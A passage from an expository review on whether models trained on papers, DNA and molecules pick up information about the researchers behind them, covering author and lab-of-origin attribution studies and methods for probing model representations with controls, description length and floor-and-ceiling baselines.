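Recognising a laboratory's favourite molecules is harder to classify. Chemists leave traces of their habits in real datasets, and a model trained only on molecules and their measured potency might learn from such traces. For example, one laboratory might attach the same side group to most of its compounds and publish only the most potent. The model could then develop an internal state that responds to the side group and raises the predicted potency. That state contains readable information about the laboratory, and the model uses it, but the model has no concept of a laboratory and makes the same prediction for a given molecule whoever made it.

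Dretske discussed a similar problem with ocean bacteria that oxygen can kill. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. The problem is whether the magnets represent the sediment or only the direction of north. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. By that standard, the chemistry model represents a side group. The case that it represents the laboratory would be stronger if it could learn the laboratory's other habits and treat them all as signs of the same source.

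Millikan's account could give a different answer, because it depends on why responding to the state improved the model's predictions. The state represents some chemistry if the side group makes molecules potent. But if the side group does nothing, and the predictions improved only because this laboratory publishes its strongest compounds, the state arguably represents the laboratory's work. On either account, the model has learned only a regularity, so it could not predict what the laboratory would make if its supplier ran out of the side group.

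A model can predict that authors will report a result as statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance if there were no real effect) without representing why authors prefer significant results. If 90% of the abstracts in its training data report significant results, it can be right 90% of the time on similar abstracts by always predicting significance. It might also predict significance because it has learned the relevant biology and the effect is real.

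A model that represents researchers as responding to incentives should change its prediction when the incentive changes. If a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results, the researchers have less reason to look for a significant one. But a model could have learned from published examples that such studies report fewer significant results. Better evidence would come from an incentive that is absent from the training data, such as a bonus from a funder for nonsignificant results.

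A model may also complete author lists from memory. If it continues "Ito, Brandt and" with "Okafor", it may have seen that list in training. If it can suggest plausible co-authors for a new paper, it has learned a regularity about who works with whom, though possibly only about names. Dretske argues that you can't know Jimmy is home by seeing him come in if it might be his twin brother. Similarly, a model that mixes up the co-authors of two researchers called J. Ito is tracking a name, not a person. To meet the predictive grade, it would have to predict how the list would change if, say, Ito and Brandt fell out over author order.

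## Traces of researchers in papers, molecules and DNA

Papers, engineered DNA and drug-like molecules all carry information about the people who produced them, and a fairly simple program can often use it to name the author or laboratory. Researchers built most of these programs specifically to find authors. In terms of the four grades, the results therefore show that the information is present, but not that a model trained for another purpose would learn it. Learning it would help such a model, though, whenever knowing who did the work makes the work easier to predict.

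### Authors of papers

Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a program to identify who wrote anonymous papers. They used preprints from arXiv, a server for papers in physics, mathematics and computer science. Their main test had 2,070 candidate authors with about 99 papers each.

arXiv identifies authors only by name, so two people called J. Ito would share an entry. To deal with this, the team dropped any name whose abstracts fell into more than one cluster of subject matter. This must also have removed some individual researchers who work on unrelated subjects, and the authors who remained were probably easier to identify.

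The program takes two inputs. The first is the paper's text, without the header that gives the title, names and affiliations, cut into pieces of up to 512 words. DistilBERT, a small language model, turns each piece into 768 numbers. The second input is a count of how often each common surname appears in the reference list, which a small network compresses to 128 numbers. A classifier combines the two and gives every candidate a probability. DistilBERT is a general model, trained first on books and Wikipedia and then on papers, rather than one trained on scientific literature from the start.

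The team trained the program on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest. An answer counted as correct if it named any of the paper's authors. Random guessing would be right about once in 2,000 tries.

| Input | Papers attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Cited surnames, without self-citations | 43.3% |
| First 512 words | 49.7% |
| Cited surnames | 54.3% |
| First 512 words and cited surnames | 60.5% |
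| Full text | 70.0% |
| Full text and cited surnames | 73.4% |

The program identified authors more accurately from the surnames in the reference list than from the abstract and introduction. About 11% of the references were self-citations, and removing them lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. The program was still right 43% of the time, presumably because researchers keep citing the same groups.

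With the full text available, the reference list added only about three points. The extra text may help because it contains more of the author's subject and style. But Bauersfeld and colleagues' clean-up keeps everything between the abstract and the reference list, which in many papers includes the acknowledgements, so some of the improvement from the extra text could come from grant numbers and the names of thanked colleagues.

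Authors with more papers were easier to identify. With 25 papers per author, accuracy fell only from 62.5% among 226 candidates to 56.4% among 5,292.

These accuracies put a lower limit on how much a paper reveals about its author. Suppose you hear the program's answer. To be sure of the true author, you still need to know whether the answer is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other candidates to choose. With N candidates and an error rate of e, the remaining uncertainty is at most

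$$H(A\mid T)\le -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)+e\log_2(N-1)$$

This is Fano's inequality, where A is the author and T is the paper, including its reference list. With 2,070 candidates and an error rate of 26.6%, the right-hand side is about 3.8 bits. If all the candidates were equally likely, the initial uncertainty was 11 bits, so a paper provides at least 7.2 bits about who wrote it.

Much of that information is about the subject. A paper on knot theory is unlikely to be by an astronomer, whatever its style. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) had a general language model pick which of five people wrote an abstract. Its accuracy was 69% when the other four were random researchers and 42% when they were from the same field, compared with 20% for guessing.

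Bauersfeld and colleagues had to train their program on many labelled papers by each author, but the newest general chat models can name authors without such training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on papers about language processing that had appeared on arXiv in October 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without web access or a list of candidates, the model correctly named at least one author for 46% of the papers.

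Desai and colleagues asked another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, how well it knew each person before showing it any text. It later identified who wrote 78% of the published peer reviews by people it said it knew well, and under 2% of all texts by people it said it did not know at all. So a model can learn about authors in ordinary training and use that knowledge in its answers. But these models also trained on web pages, and Desai and colleagues did not test a model trained only on papers.

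Recognising authors would still help a language model trained only on papers to predict text. The gain per token is tiny on average but concentrated in a few places. For example, if the model has inferred by the end of the introduction that the paper is probably by Ito, it can predict the next citation much better.

### Laboratories that built the DNA

Genetic engineers often work with plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes into cells. Many laboratories deposit their plasmids in a repository called Addgene, which records who sent each one. In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) trained a neural network on the DNA sequences of 42,364 of these plasmids from 2,230 laboratories. Its first guess was the right laboratory 48% of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right one 70% of the time.

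Nielsen and Voigt found that there was often no "smoking gun". Each design choice was common, but few laboratories made the same combination of choices. Alley and colleagues (2020) describe these kinds of choices in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*. Engineers choose a promoter (the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on), the genes, a method for joining the pieces, and which of several DNA sequences to use to encode the same protein.

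In 2020, the organisation altLabs ran a public competition, the Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, to improve on these results. The aim was partly to credit designers and partly to trace misused DNA. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data covered 81,833 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. Laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids went into a single "unknown" category, which left 1,314 possible answers. Teams also received a few facts about each plasmid, such as its host species and the antibiotics it gives resistance to.

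Engineers often build new plasmids by modifying old ones, so a random split would have put near-copies in both the training and the test data. Each family of related plasmids was therefore kept on one side of the split. The families were identified from acknowledgements in Addgene's records, so if a plasmid was based on another but its record didn't acknowledge this, the two could still have ended up on opposite sides.

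The organisers ranked 299 teams by how often the right laboratory was in their top ten guesses.

| Method | First guess correct | In top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt's neural network | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues' neural network | 70% | 85% |
| Winning team | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Average of the four prizewinners' predictions | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The unknown category, which held 7.5% of the sequences, slightly inflated the top-ten scores. The best teams learned to include it among their ten guesses for far more than 7.5% of sequences. Excluding the category lowered the average score of the top tenth of teams by only 0.7 percentage points.

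Three of the four prizewinning teams combined several models, including convolutional neural networks, which look for short patterns anywhere in a sequence. The winners added a model that counted k-mers, which are runs of k letters in the DNA. The third-place team used no neural network. It compared k-mers and combined the evidence with naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats each clue as independent. This took 0.66 hours on an ordinary processor, while similarly accurate neural networks needed more than 40 hours on a graphics processor. The third-place team's top-ten accuracy was close to the winners', but its first guesses were much less reliable.

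Even matching sequences against known fragments works fairly well. In *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021) used this method to identify the correct laboratory on the first guess 76% of the time, and could show which fragments pointed to each laboratory.

In *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, Camargo, Soares and colleagues (2021) found something closer to general knowledge of how laboratories differ. Their network gives every plasmid and laboratory a position in the same space, and training moves plasmids towards the laboratories that made them. In one experiment, they removed 50 laboratories from the training data, then represented each with a single plasmid chosen at random. They repeated this 100 times with different laboratories.

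The network ranked the right laboratory seventh or better for that laboratory's other plasmids half the time, but in a tenth of cases it ranked the right laboratory below 685th. It had never trained on these laboratories, so it must have learned which features of a plasmid tend to vary between laboratories and stay the same within one.

All of these programs received laboratory names during training. A DNA model trained only to predict the next letter gets no names, but the same patterns could still improve its predictions. If a sequence begins with one laboratory's usual promoter, that laboratory's usual resistance gene becomes more likely later in the sequence. The attribution studies did not test whether such a model learns these patterns.

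### Chemists who made the molecules

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, suspected that models that predict the effects of drugs similarly rely on recognising the chemist behind a compound instead of learning how its chemistry works. The idea came from a meeting where an experienced chemist looked at some compounds and recognised whose they were.

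Blevins and Quigley took their data from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects on proteins, compiled largely from published papers. Their models were therefore trained on the literature in a broad sense, though not on any prose. The two researchers selected the 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules each. An "author" here is closer to a research group than to an individual, because the database does not record who designed a molecule and they credited each one to everyone on the paper's author list, including any biologists who had only tested it.

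Blevins and Quigley described each molecule with a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that record which small groups of atoms it contains. A gradient-boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then predicted the author from the fingerprint. Chemists often make dozens of variants on one core structure, so Blevins and Quigley never split molecules with the same core between the training and test data.

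The model's first guess was one of the paper's authors 27% of the time. Its top five guesses included an author 60% of the time, and its top ten did 68% of the time. The model could barely recognise some chemists, while others had very distinctive styles. For example, it correctly named Carrie Haskell-Luevano, who works on unusual ring-shaped molecules built from modified amino acids, for 75.5% of her held-out molecules.

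### The author information in bits

Accuracy measures only whether the model's first guess is right, so it leaves out most of the information in the model's predictions, such as whether the second guess was good. Log-loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true author. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

A baseline that ignored the molecule and used only how common each author was had a log-loss of 7.53 nats. The model that saw the molecule's structure had 3.66. The difference, converted to bits, estimates how much the structure reveals about the author:

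$$\frac{7.53-3.66}{\ln 2}=\frac{3.87}{0.693}\approx 5.6\ \text{bits}$$

Identifying one of 1,815 equally likely authors takes 10.8 bits, and a single molecule provides about half of that. The model's perplexity over authors is about 39, the exponential of 3.66.

The estimate of 5.6 bits could be too high or too low. Giving all 1,815 authors the same probability would produce a log-loss of ln 1,815, or 7.50 nats, and the baseline did slightly worse than that. The true initial uncertainty is at most 7.50 nats. If some authors had far more molecules than others, it would be lower, and the estimate would be too high.

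On the other hand, a better model might extract more from the same fingerprints. Co-authorship probably hides some information too. If a molecule comes from a paper with three of the listed authors and each counts as a separate answer, even a perfect model can at best give each a probability of one third. It would lose 1.1 nats on every such molecule even when it has the right research group.

### Whether the author predicts the effect

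Blevins and Quigley next tried to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. They gave a second model the protein's identity and the 1,815 author probabilities from the first model, but not the fingerprint. About a quarter of the molecule–protein pairs in the data were active.

They measured performance mainly with AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random active pair above a random inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision puts more weight on whether the highest-ranked pairs are active.

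| Input | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Structure and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, structure and protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

AUROC varied by more than 0.06 between random splits of the data, so the gap of 0.004 between authors and structure is negligible. Structure had a somewhat larger advantage in average precision. But an AUROC of 0.656 is not very good, so the author probabilities matched a weak model of chemistry and might fall well behind a strong one.

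Recognising the chemist could help a model predict activity because research groups spend years on the same proteins and tend to publish variants of compounds that already work. Suppose 25% of all compound-protein pairs are active, but 60% of one group's compounds are active against the protein it studies most. For these compounds, a model that always predicts 25% has an average log-loss of 1.37 bits, while a model that recognises the group and predicts 60% has a log-loss of 0.97 bits. Training rewards this reduction of 0.4 bits just as it would reward the same reduction from learning some chemistry.

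Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can do well on this benchmark by learning "the sociology of the dataset". However, one of their own checks makes this harder to accept. They trained simple linear probes to reconstruct parts of a molecule's fingerprint from its author probabilities, and the probes reached a median AUROC of about 0.9.

Much of the fingerprint can be recovered from the numbers the second model was given, although it was not given the fingerprint itself. They measure how closely a molecule resembles the work of each of 1,815 chemists, and together they describe the molecule in detail. If a molecule scores highly for two groups whose work has only a certain ring in common, it probably contains that ring. The second model might therefore have learned some chemistry, such as the fact that the ring binds to the protein, even though its inputs were scores for named chemists.

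Blevins and Quigley take the probe result as further evidence that style and structure are closely entangled in public data. They are probably right, but if so, we can't tell from the similar scores which one the second model used.

As a control, one could sort the molecules into 1,815 made-up "authors" by structural similarity alone, train a model to predict these labels, and use its probabilities to predict activity. If they worked as well as the probabilities for real authors, the real authors would offer no advantage over groups of similar molecules. Another test would evaluate the models only on molecules from authors absent from training, which should remove much of the benefit of recognising a particular chemist. Blevins and Quigley recommend splitting data by author in future benchmarks but don't report results from such a split.

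Two details of the experiment may also have made the author probabilities look more useful than they are. Blevins and Quigley stored the first model's predictions and then drew new random splits for the second, so many of the molecules used to evaluate the second model had probably been in the first model's training data, labeled with their real authors. The first model's probabilities could therefore reflect the real author more closely for those molecules than for new ones. Blevins and Quigley also describe the molecular-weight baseline inconsistently, once with the protein's identity and once without. If it did not include the protein's identity, the experiment has no baseline for what that information achieves on its own.

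The 5.6 bits do not depend on any of this. The molecules contain a good deal of information about who made them, and an activity model could benefit from using it. It is still unknown whether ordinary activity models do.

### What scientists will publish next

Information about researchers is more obviously useful to a model that predicts future discoveries, because people decide what to study. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, used it to predict the materials that scientists would link to a valuable property and the drugs they would link to a disease. They used about 1.5 million papers on inorganic materials and 27.5 million biomedical papers.

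They treated each paper as a link between the authors, materials and properties in it, and took random walks through the resulting network. For example, a walk might start at ferroelectricity, an electric polarisation that an outside field can reverse, and move to a random paper that mentions it. From there it moves to a random author or material in that paper, then to another paper with the same author or material, and so on for up to 20 steps. If a ferroelectricity researcher once worked on lead titanate, some walks will reach it through that researcher. This is meant to reflect how scientists tend to think of materials that they or their collaborators have already come across.

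Sourati and Evans took 250,000 walks for each property. They then deleted the authors from the sequences and trained Word2Vec, a method that assigns similar lists of numbers to words that occur near each other, on what was left. Their predictions were the 50 materials most similar to the property. The model therefore contains no author names. The deleted authors influenced it only through which materials ended up close together, and deleting names from a training corpus would not remove that influence.

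For comparison, they applied Word2Vec to the text of the abstracts, as an earlier study had done. Both versions are very small, simple models trained on the literature. For three energy-related properties, predictions from papers published before 2001 were on average about twice as precise with the walks as with the text. For drugs against 100 diseases, precision was 43% higher with the walks.

The largest gain was for COVID-19. Of the drugs that the walks selected at the start of 2020, 36% to 38% entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% of those selected from text. Sourati and Evans describe the first rate as 350% to 400% higher, but it is 3.6 to 3.8 times the second, an increase of 260% to 280%. The summary of their earlier version, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), gives the figure as 260%.

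Only part of the gain came from information about researchers. Walks that moved only through materials and ignored authors still did substantially better than the text-based method. Sourati and Evans suspect this is because abstracts are full of vague words from which Word2Vec learns nothing about materials. For photovoltaics, which convert light to electricity, leaving out the authors made little difference.

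They also trained a graph neural network, a model that works directly on the links, with and without authors. Comparing the two versions gives a better idea of what including authors added.

| Property | Correct predictions with authors | Without authors |
|---|---|---|
| Thermoelectricity (electricity from heat) | 62% | 48% |
| Ferroelectricity | 58% | 50% |
| Photovoltaics | 74% | 58% |

Including authors raised the number of correct predictions in a list of 50 by four to eight. With this method, the gain was largest for photovoltaics, where it had been small for the walks, so how much authors help seems to depend on the method.

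In addition to materials, the network could predict which researchers would publish discoveries about a property. Sourati and Evans took short walks through the network from each property, passing through a single material, and listed the 50 authors these walks were most likely to reach. On average, 40% of those listed for thermoelectricity or ferroelectricity published a discovery about that property in the following year, as did 20% of those listed for photovoltaics. The predictions required only a record of who had worked on what, with no psychological information.

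### Predicting nature or predicting scientists

The definition of a discovery varied between these tests. For the energy-related materials, it was the first paper to mention the material together with the property. For most of the diseases, it was a link between drug and disease that expert curators had accepted. For COVID-19, it was the registration of a clinical trial, whether or not the drug turned out to work, so the COVID-19 test measured only how well people's decisions about what to try could be predicted.

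The gain from the walks was smallest for the curated links and largest for the trials. We would expect this if knowledge of researchers mainly helps to predict researchers. But the tests also differed in other ways, including how much research already existed and how far ahead the model had to predict, so the pattern is only suggestive.

For a positive finding, the two kinds of prediction fit together like this:

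$$P(\text{published})=P(\text{studied})\times P(\text{works}\mid\text{studied})\times P(\text{published}\mid\text{studied and works})$$

Only the middle factor depends mainly on nature. Suppose material X has an 80% chance of having some property, but only a 5% chance that anyone will study it soon. Material Y has a 20% chance of having the property and a 60% chance that someone will study it soon. If scientists publish every success, the chance of a published discovery is 4% for X and 12% for Y. A model that learns to predict publications should therefore rank Y first, although X is four times as likely to have the property.

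Sourati and Evans found signs of this difference. They built a second predictor that could favour materials far from the researchers who study a property, as long as the literature suggested the materials were plausible. They called its suggestions "alien" hypotheses. When the predictor favoured distant materials more strongly, fewer of the discoveries it predicted were later published, and those that were took longer to appear.

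They judged the untested predictions using scores from outside the literature model, including quantum-mechanical calculations for thermoelectric materials and protein-interaction data for drugs. As the preference for distant materials increased, the publication rate fell much sooner than the scores did. With a moderate preference, the scores were often higher on average than those of the discoveries scientists published. The scores are theoretical, not experimental, but they suggest that a model can get worse at predicting what scientists will publish without getting worse at predicting which materials and drugs have the desired properties.

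Most literature-trained models learn from the published record, which mixes information about nature with information about researchers. BrainBench has the same limitation, since its correct answers are the results that neuroscientists published. Developers who wanted a model to learn only about nature would need another source of correct answers, such as measurements of materials chosen at random.

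## Reading authors and institutions from a model's internal activity

The attribution programs learned from labelled examples. A model trained without such labels may have learned the same kind of information. To check, a tester can train a probe to predict authors or institutions from the model's representations, without changing the model itself.

### A probing experiment, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the neuroscience GPT-2's representations reveal which university a paper came from. The tester first chooses the labels, for example 40 universities with 100 papers each. A paper with authors at two of the 40 would have two right answers, so it is simplest to leave such papers out. The papers should be from after 2022, when the model's training corpus ends, because the model may have memorised older ones.

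Next, the tester has to remove the bylines, addresses, email domains, acknowledgements and any sentence that names the university's ethics committee. Otherwise a successful probe may show only that the university's name was in the text.

The tester then runs the model on each paper without changing its weights and saves the activations, the numbers that make up the representation at each layer. To get a single list of 768 numbers for the whole text, the tester can average the activations across tokens or use those of the last token. In a next-token model, only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text.

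Each layer gets its own linear probe. If h is the list of 768 numbers for a paper, the probe gives university k the probability

$$p(k\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{40}\exp(w_j\cdot h+b_j)}$$

Here wₖ is a list of 768 weights for university k, and bₖ is a constant. Training looks for the weights and constants that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{40}\lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

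where yᵢ is the true university of paper i. The first term is the log-loss. The second is the regularisation, which penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This probe has 30,760 adjustable numbers and at most 4,000 papers to learn from. Without a penalty, it could fit its training papers perfectly by using coincidences that don't hold for other papers.

Finally, the tester scores the probe on papers that were not used to train it. The tester should hold out whole laboratories rather than split the papers at random. If a laboratory has papers in both the training and test sets, the probe can get the university right by matching the paper to a laboratory from training.

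*Represented but misread* (2026) illustrates current practice. It probed six families of general language models for information about authorship, using a regularised logistic regression at every layer and holding out whole groups of texts from the same source. It then repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, which should bring the score down to chance. To compare models, it used the layer two-thirds of the way through each network. Fixing the layer in advance is sensible, because a tester who tries 12 layers and reports the best test score will overstate the result a little. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) studies the separate question of where in a network author signal appears.

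### Control tasks

Suppose the probe identifies the right university for 62% of unseen papers, when guessing would get 2.5%. But a probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the task without much help from the representation.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a general language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. ELMo's training can't have taught it random labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

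| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network gained only a tenth of a point on the real task but was far better at memorising, which is a good reason to use a linear probe.

If the same authors appear in the training and test papers, the tester can assign a random university to each author, rather than a random label to each word, and train a second probe on those assignments. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the first may simply have memorised who works where. This control is useless when the split holds out whole laboratories, because a probe can't predict a random label for an author absent from its training papers.

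A tester can also design the control to check for a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed two general models for whether an internal state from their step-by-step reasoning would help them solve a task. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control. A tester who suspects that a probe for universities relies on the journal could similarly shuffle the university labels among papers from the same journal.

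Selectivity can mislead, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents it as a check on probes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed general language models for the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, accuracy was 80% to 100% in the early layers, while selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani take this to mean that the probes mostly relied on surface correlations. But their control task gave each word a random label, so a representation that identifies words very well makes that task easy too. An author probe could have the same problem. The better a model distinguishes authors, the more easily a probe can memorise a random university for each one, so selectivity could be low even when the author signal is strong.

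*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related failure. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

### Untrained networks

Another baseline is the same network with random weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word embeddings (the numbers it starts with for each word) but had random weights in the layers above. Probes on the random copy identified 95.7% of parts of speech, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. For named entities, such as people and places, the figures were 93.5% for the random copy and 95.0% for the trained model.

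Layers with random weights scramble the words without erasing them, so a probe can still learn which scrambled patterns go with which label. An untrained neuroscience GPT-2 would also preserve much of a paper's vocabulary in its activations. If a probe that predicts the university scored 55% on the untrained network and 62% on the trained one, training would have added only seven percentage points.

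### Description length

Voita and Titov argue that accuracy doesn't show how difficult it was for the probe to learn the labels. They instead measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations.

Suppose Alice knows which university each paper came from, and Bob has only the model's representations of the papers. Alice sends the first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its probabilities to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

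$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}})$$

where K is the number of universities, S the number of blocks, tᵢ the number of papers in the first i blocks, and p with subscript θᵢ the probe trained on those papers. If the representation makes universities easy to find, the probe learns from few examples and starts saving bits early.

For example, 1,000 labels from 16 equally likely universities take 4,000 bits without compression. The first 100 take 400 bits. If the next 300 need three bits each and the last 600 need two, the total is 2,500 bits. With a messier representation, those two groups might need 3.9 and 3.3 bits per label, for a total of 3,550, even if a probe trained on all 1,000 papers ended up equally accurate.

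In ELMo's lowest layer, a neural-network probe predicted randomly assigned part-of-speech labels more accurately (96.3%) than real ones (93.7%). Description length ranked them correctly, at 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on this layer, and accuracy ranked the labels wrongly in eight of them, while description length was right every time. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks much more clearly. Their part-of-speech accuracy differed by only two points, but their description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the method.

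### Conditional probing

A short description length doesn't tell us whether the model worked anything out, because the wording of the paper might have given the university away. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what a representation adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the representation, and subtract:

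$$\text{gain}=\text{Perf}([B;h])-\text{Perf}([B;0])$$

B is the baseline, h the representation, and the zeros fill the space where the representation would go.

Suppose simple word counts identify the university for 60 papers out of 100. The representation identifies it for only 50, but word counts get 30 of those wrong. The representation looks worse when the two are scored separately, but a probe with access to both could get as many as 90 right, 30 more than word counts alone.

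The gain estimates usable information, which is the information a chosen kind of probe can extract. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as the model processes a text.

In RoBERTa, a general language model, separate scores suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word embeddings fades, while the rest remains into much deeper layers.

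### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October, places a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the score reachable from simple inputs that the tester has specified, and the ceiling is the score reachable from the full input. For a numerical target T, simple inputs O and full input I, they are

$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad\rho_I^2=1-\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

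Each is the largest share of the variation in T that those inputs can explain. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. If a probe on the representation H scores R²_H, the share of the headroom it recovers is

$$U=\frac{R_H^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}$$

U is negative when a probe scores below the floor. For categories such as universities, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variation. Garg estimates the floor by training several standard predictors on the simple inputs, picking the one that scores best on validation data, and scoring it once on the test data.

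Suppose the university probe scores 0.62 and the ceiling is 0.70. The text includes in-text citations, and the tester calculates one floor with the cited surnames and one without.

| Simple inputs | Floor | Headroom | Share recovered by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts without cited surnames | 0.55 | 0.15 | 47% |
| Word counts with cited surnames | 0.61 | 0.09 | 11% |

Both rows use the same probe. It clearly beats a simple program that uses ordinary vocabulary, but hardly improves on one that also uses whom the authors cite. With 1,000 test papers, the probe's score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. That error alone could put the first share between about 37% and 57%, and the second between about −6% and 28%, so the second result could easily be chance.

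A tester could get almost any answer by choosing the floor after seeing the probe's score. Garg recommends stating the target and inputs beforehand and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting a series of floors, each adding something to the last.

The ceiling is harder to estimate. A tester could train the strongest available classifier on the full text, but a better classifier might score higher, and a ceiling that is too low makes U too high. The model may also have learned facts in training that are not in the text, such as where a cited researcher works. Garg therefore sets the ceiling to 1 for published probes of language models. In the example, a ceiling of 1 would reduce the two shares to 16% and 3%.

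Headroom can disappear because the floor rises or the ceiling falls. If every university in the sample used its own brand of scanner, the scanner's name would be nearly enough to identify the university, and the floor would rise towards the ceiling. If the tester used only titles, the text might reveal so little that the ceiling fell towards the floor. In either case, the tester could learn almost nothing from a probe about what the model had worked out.

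Garg used small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies to demonstrate the second problem. The score of a probe for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on noisier studies. The drop came from the data, not from a worse representation. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the headroom between them before the change and 82% after it. The gain from conditional probing roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31, and someone looking only at that gain would have wrongly blamed the representation.

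Garg also tested scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a statistical property of genes unrelated to researchers. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13, so it recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

The method can also support a claim. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) probed Llama-2, a general language model, for the locations of named places. For places around the world, spelling alone explained 61% of the variation, and the probes recovered 70% to 77% of the rest. For places in New York City, spelling alone scored 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so those scores are no evidence that the model has a map of the city. Similarly, a probe could predict an author's country from the spelling of their surname.

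### A chat model's picture of its user

Garg re-analysed published results, including one from Chen and colleagues (2024), who trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter general chat model, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations for that study, playing users with given attributes. Chen and colleagues took the probes' high accuracy as evidence that Llama-2-Chat builds an internal model of its user.

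Garg trained a linear classifier using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations. Chen and colleagues used two sets of probes. One set read the activations after a prompt that asked the model about the user, and the other read them at the end of the user's message.

| Attribute | Guessing | Wording alone | Probe after the question | Probe at the end of the message |
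|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The probes that followed a question all scored within the wording classifier's 95% confidence interval. The others scored slightly below the classifier on every attribute. U is too unstable to be useful with only two to eight points of headroom, so Garg relies on the raw scores.

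The re-analysis shows that these accuracies can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user, but it doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks one. If someone playing a pensioner mentions retirement and grandchildren, a word counter and a system with a detailed picture of the user will both get the age right. Neither result shows whether Llama-2-Chat uses the information in its answers. Testing that requires intervening on the representation.

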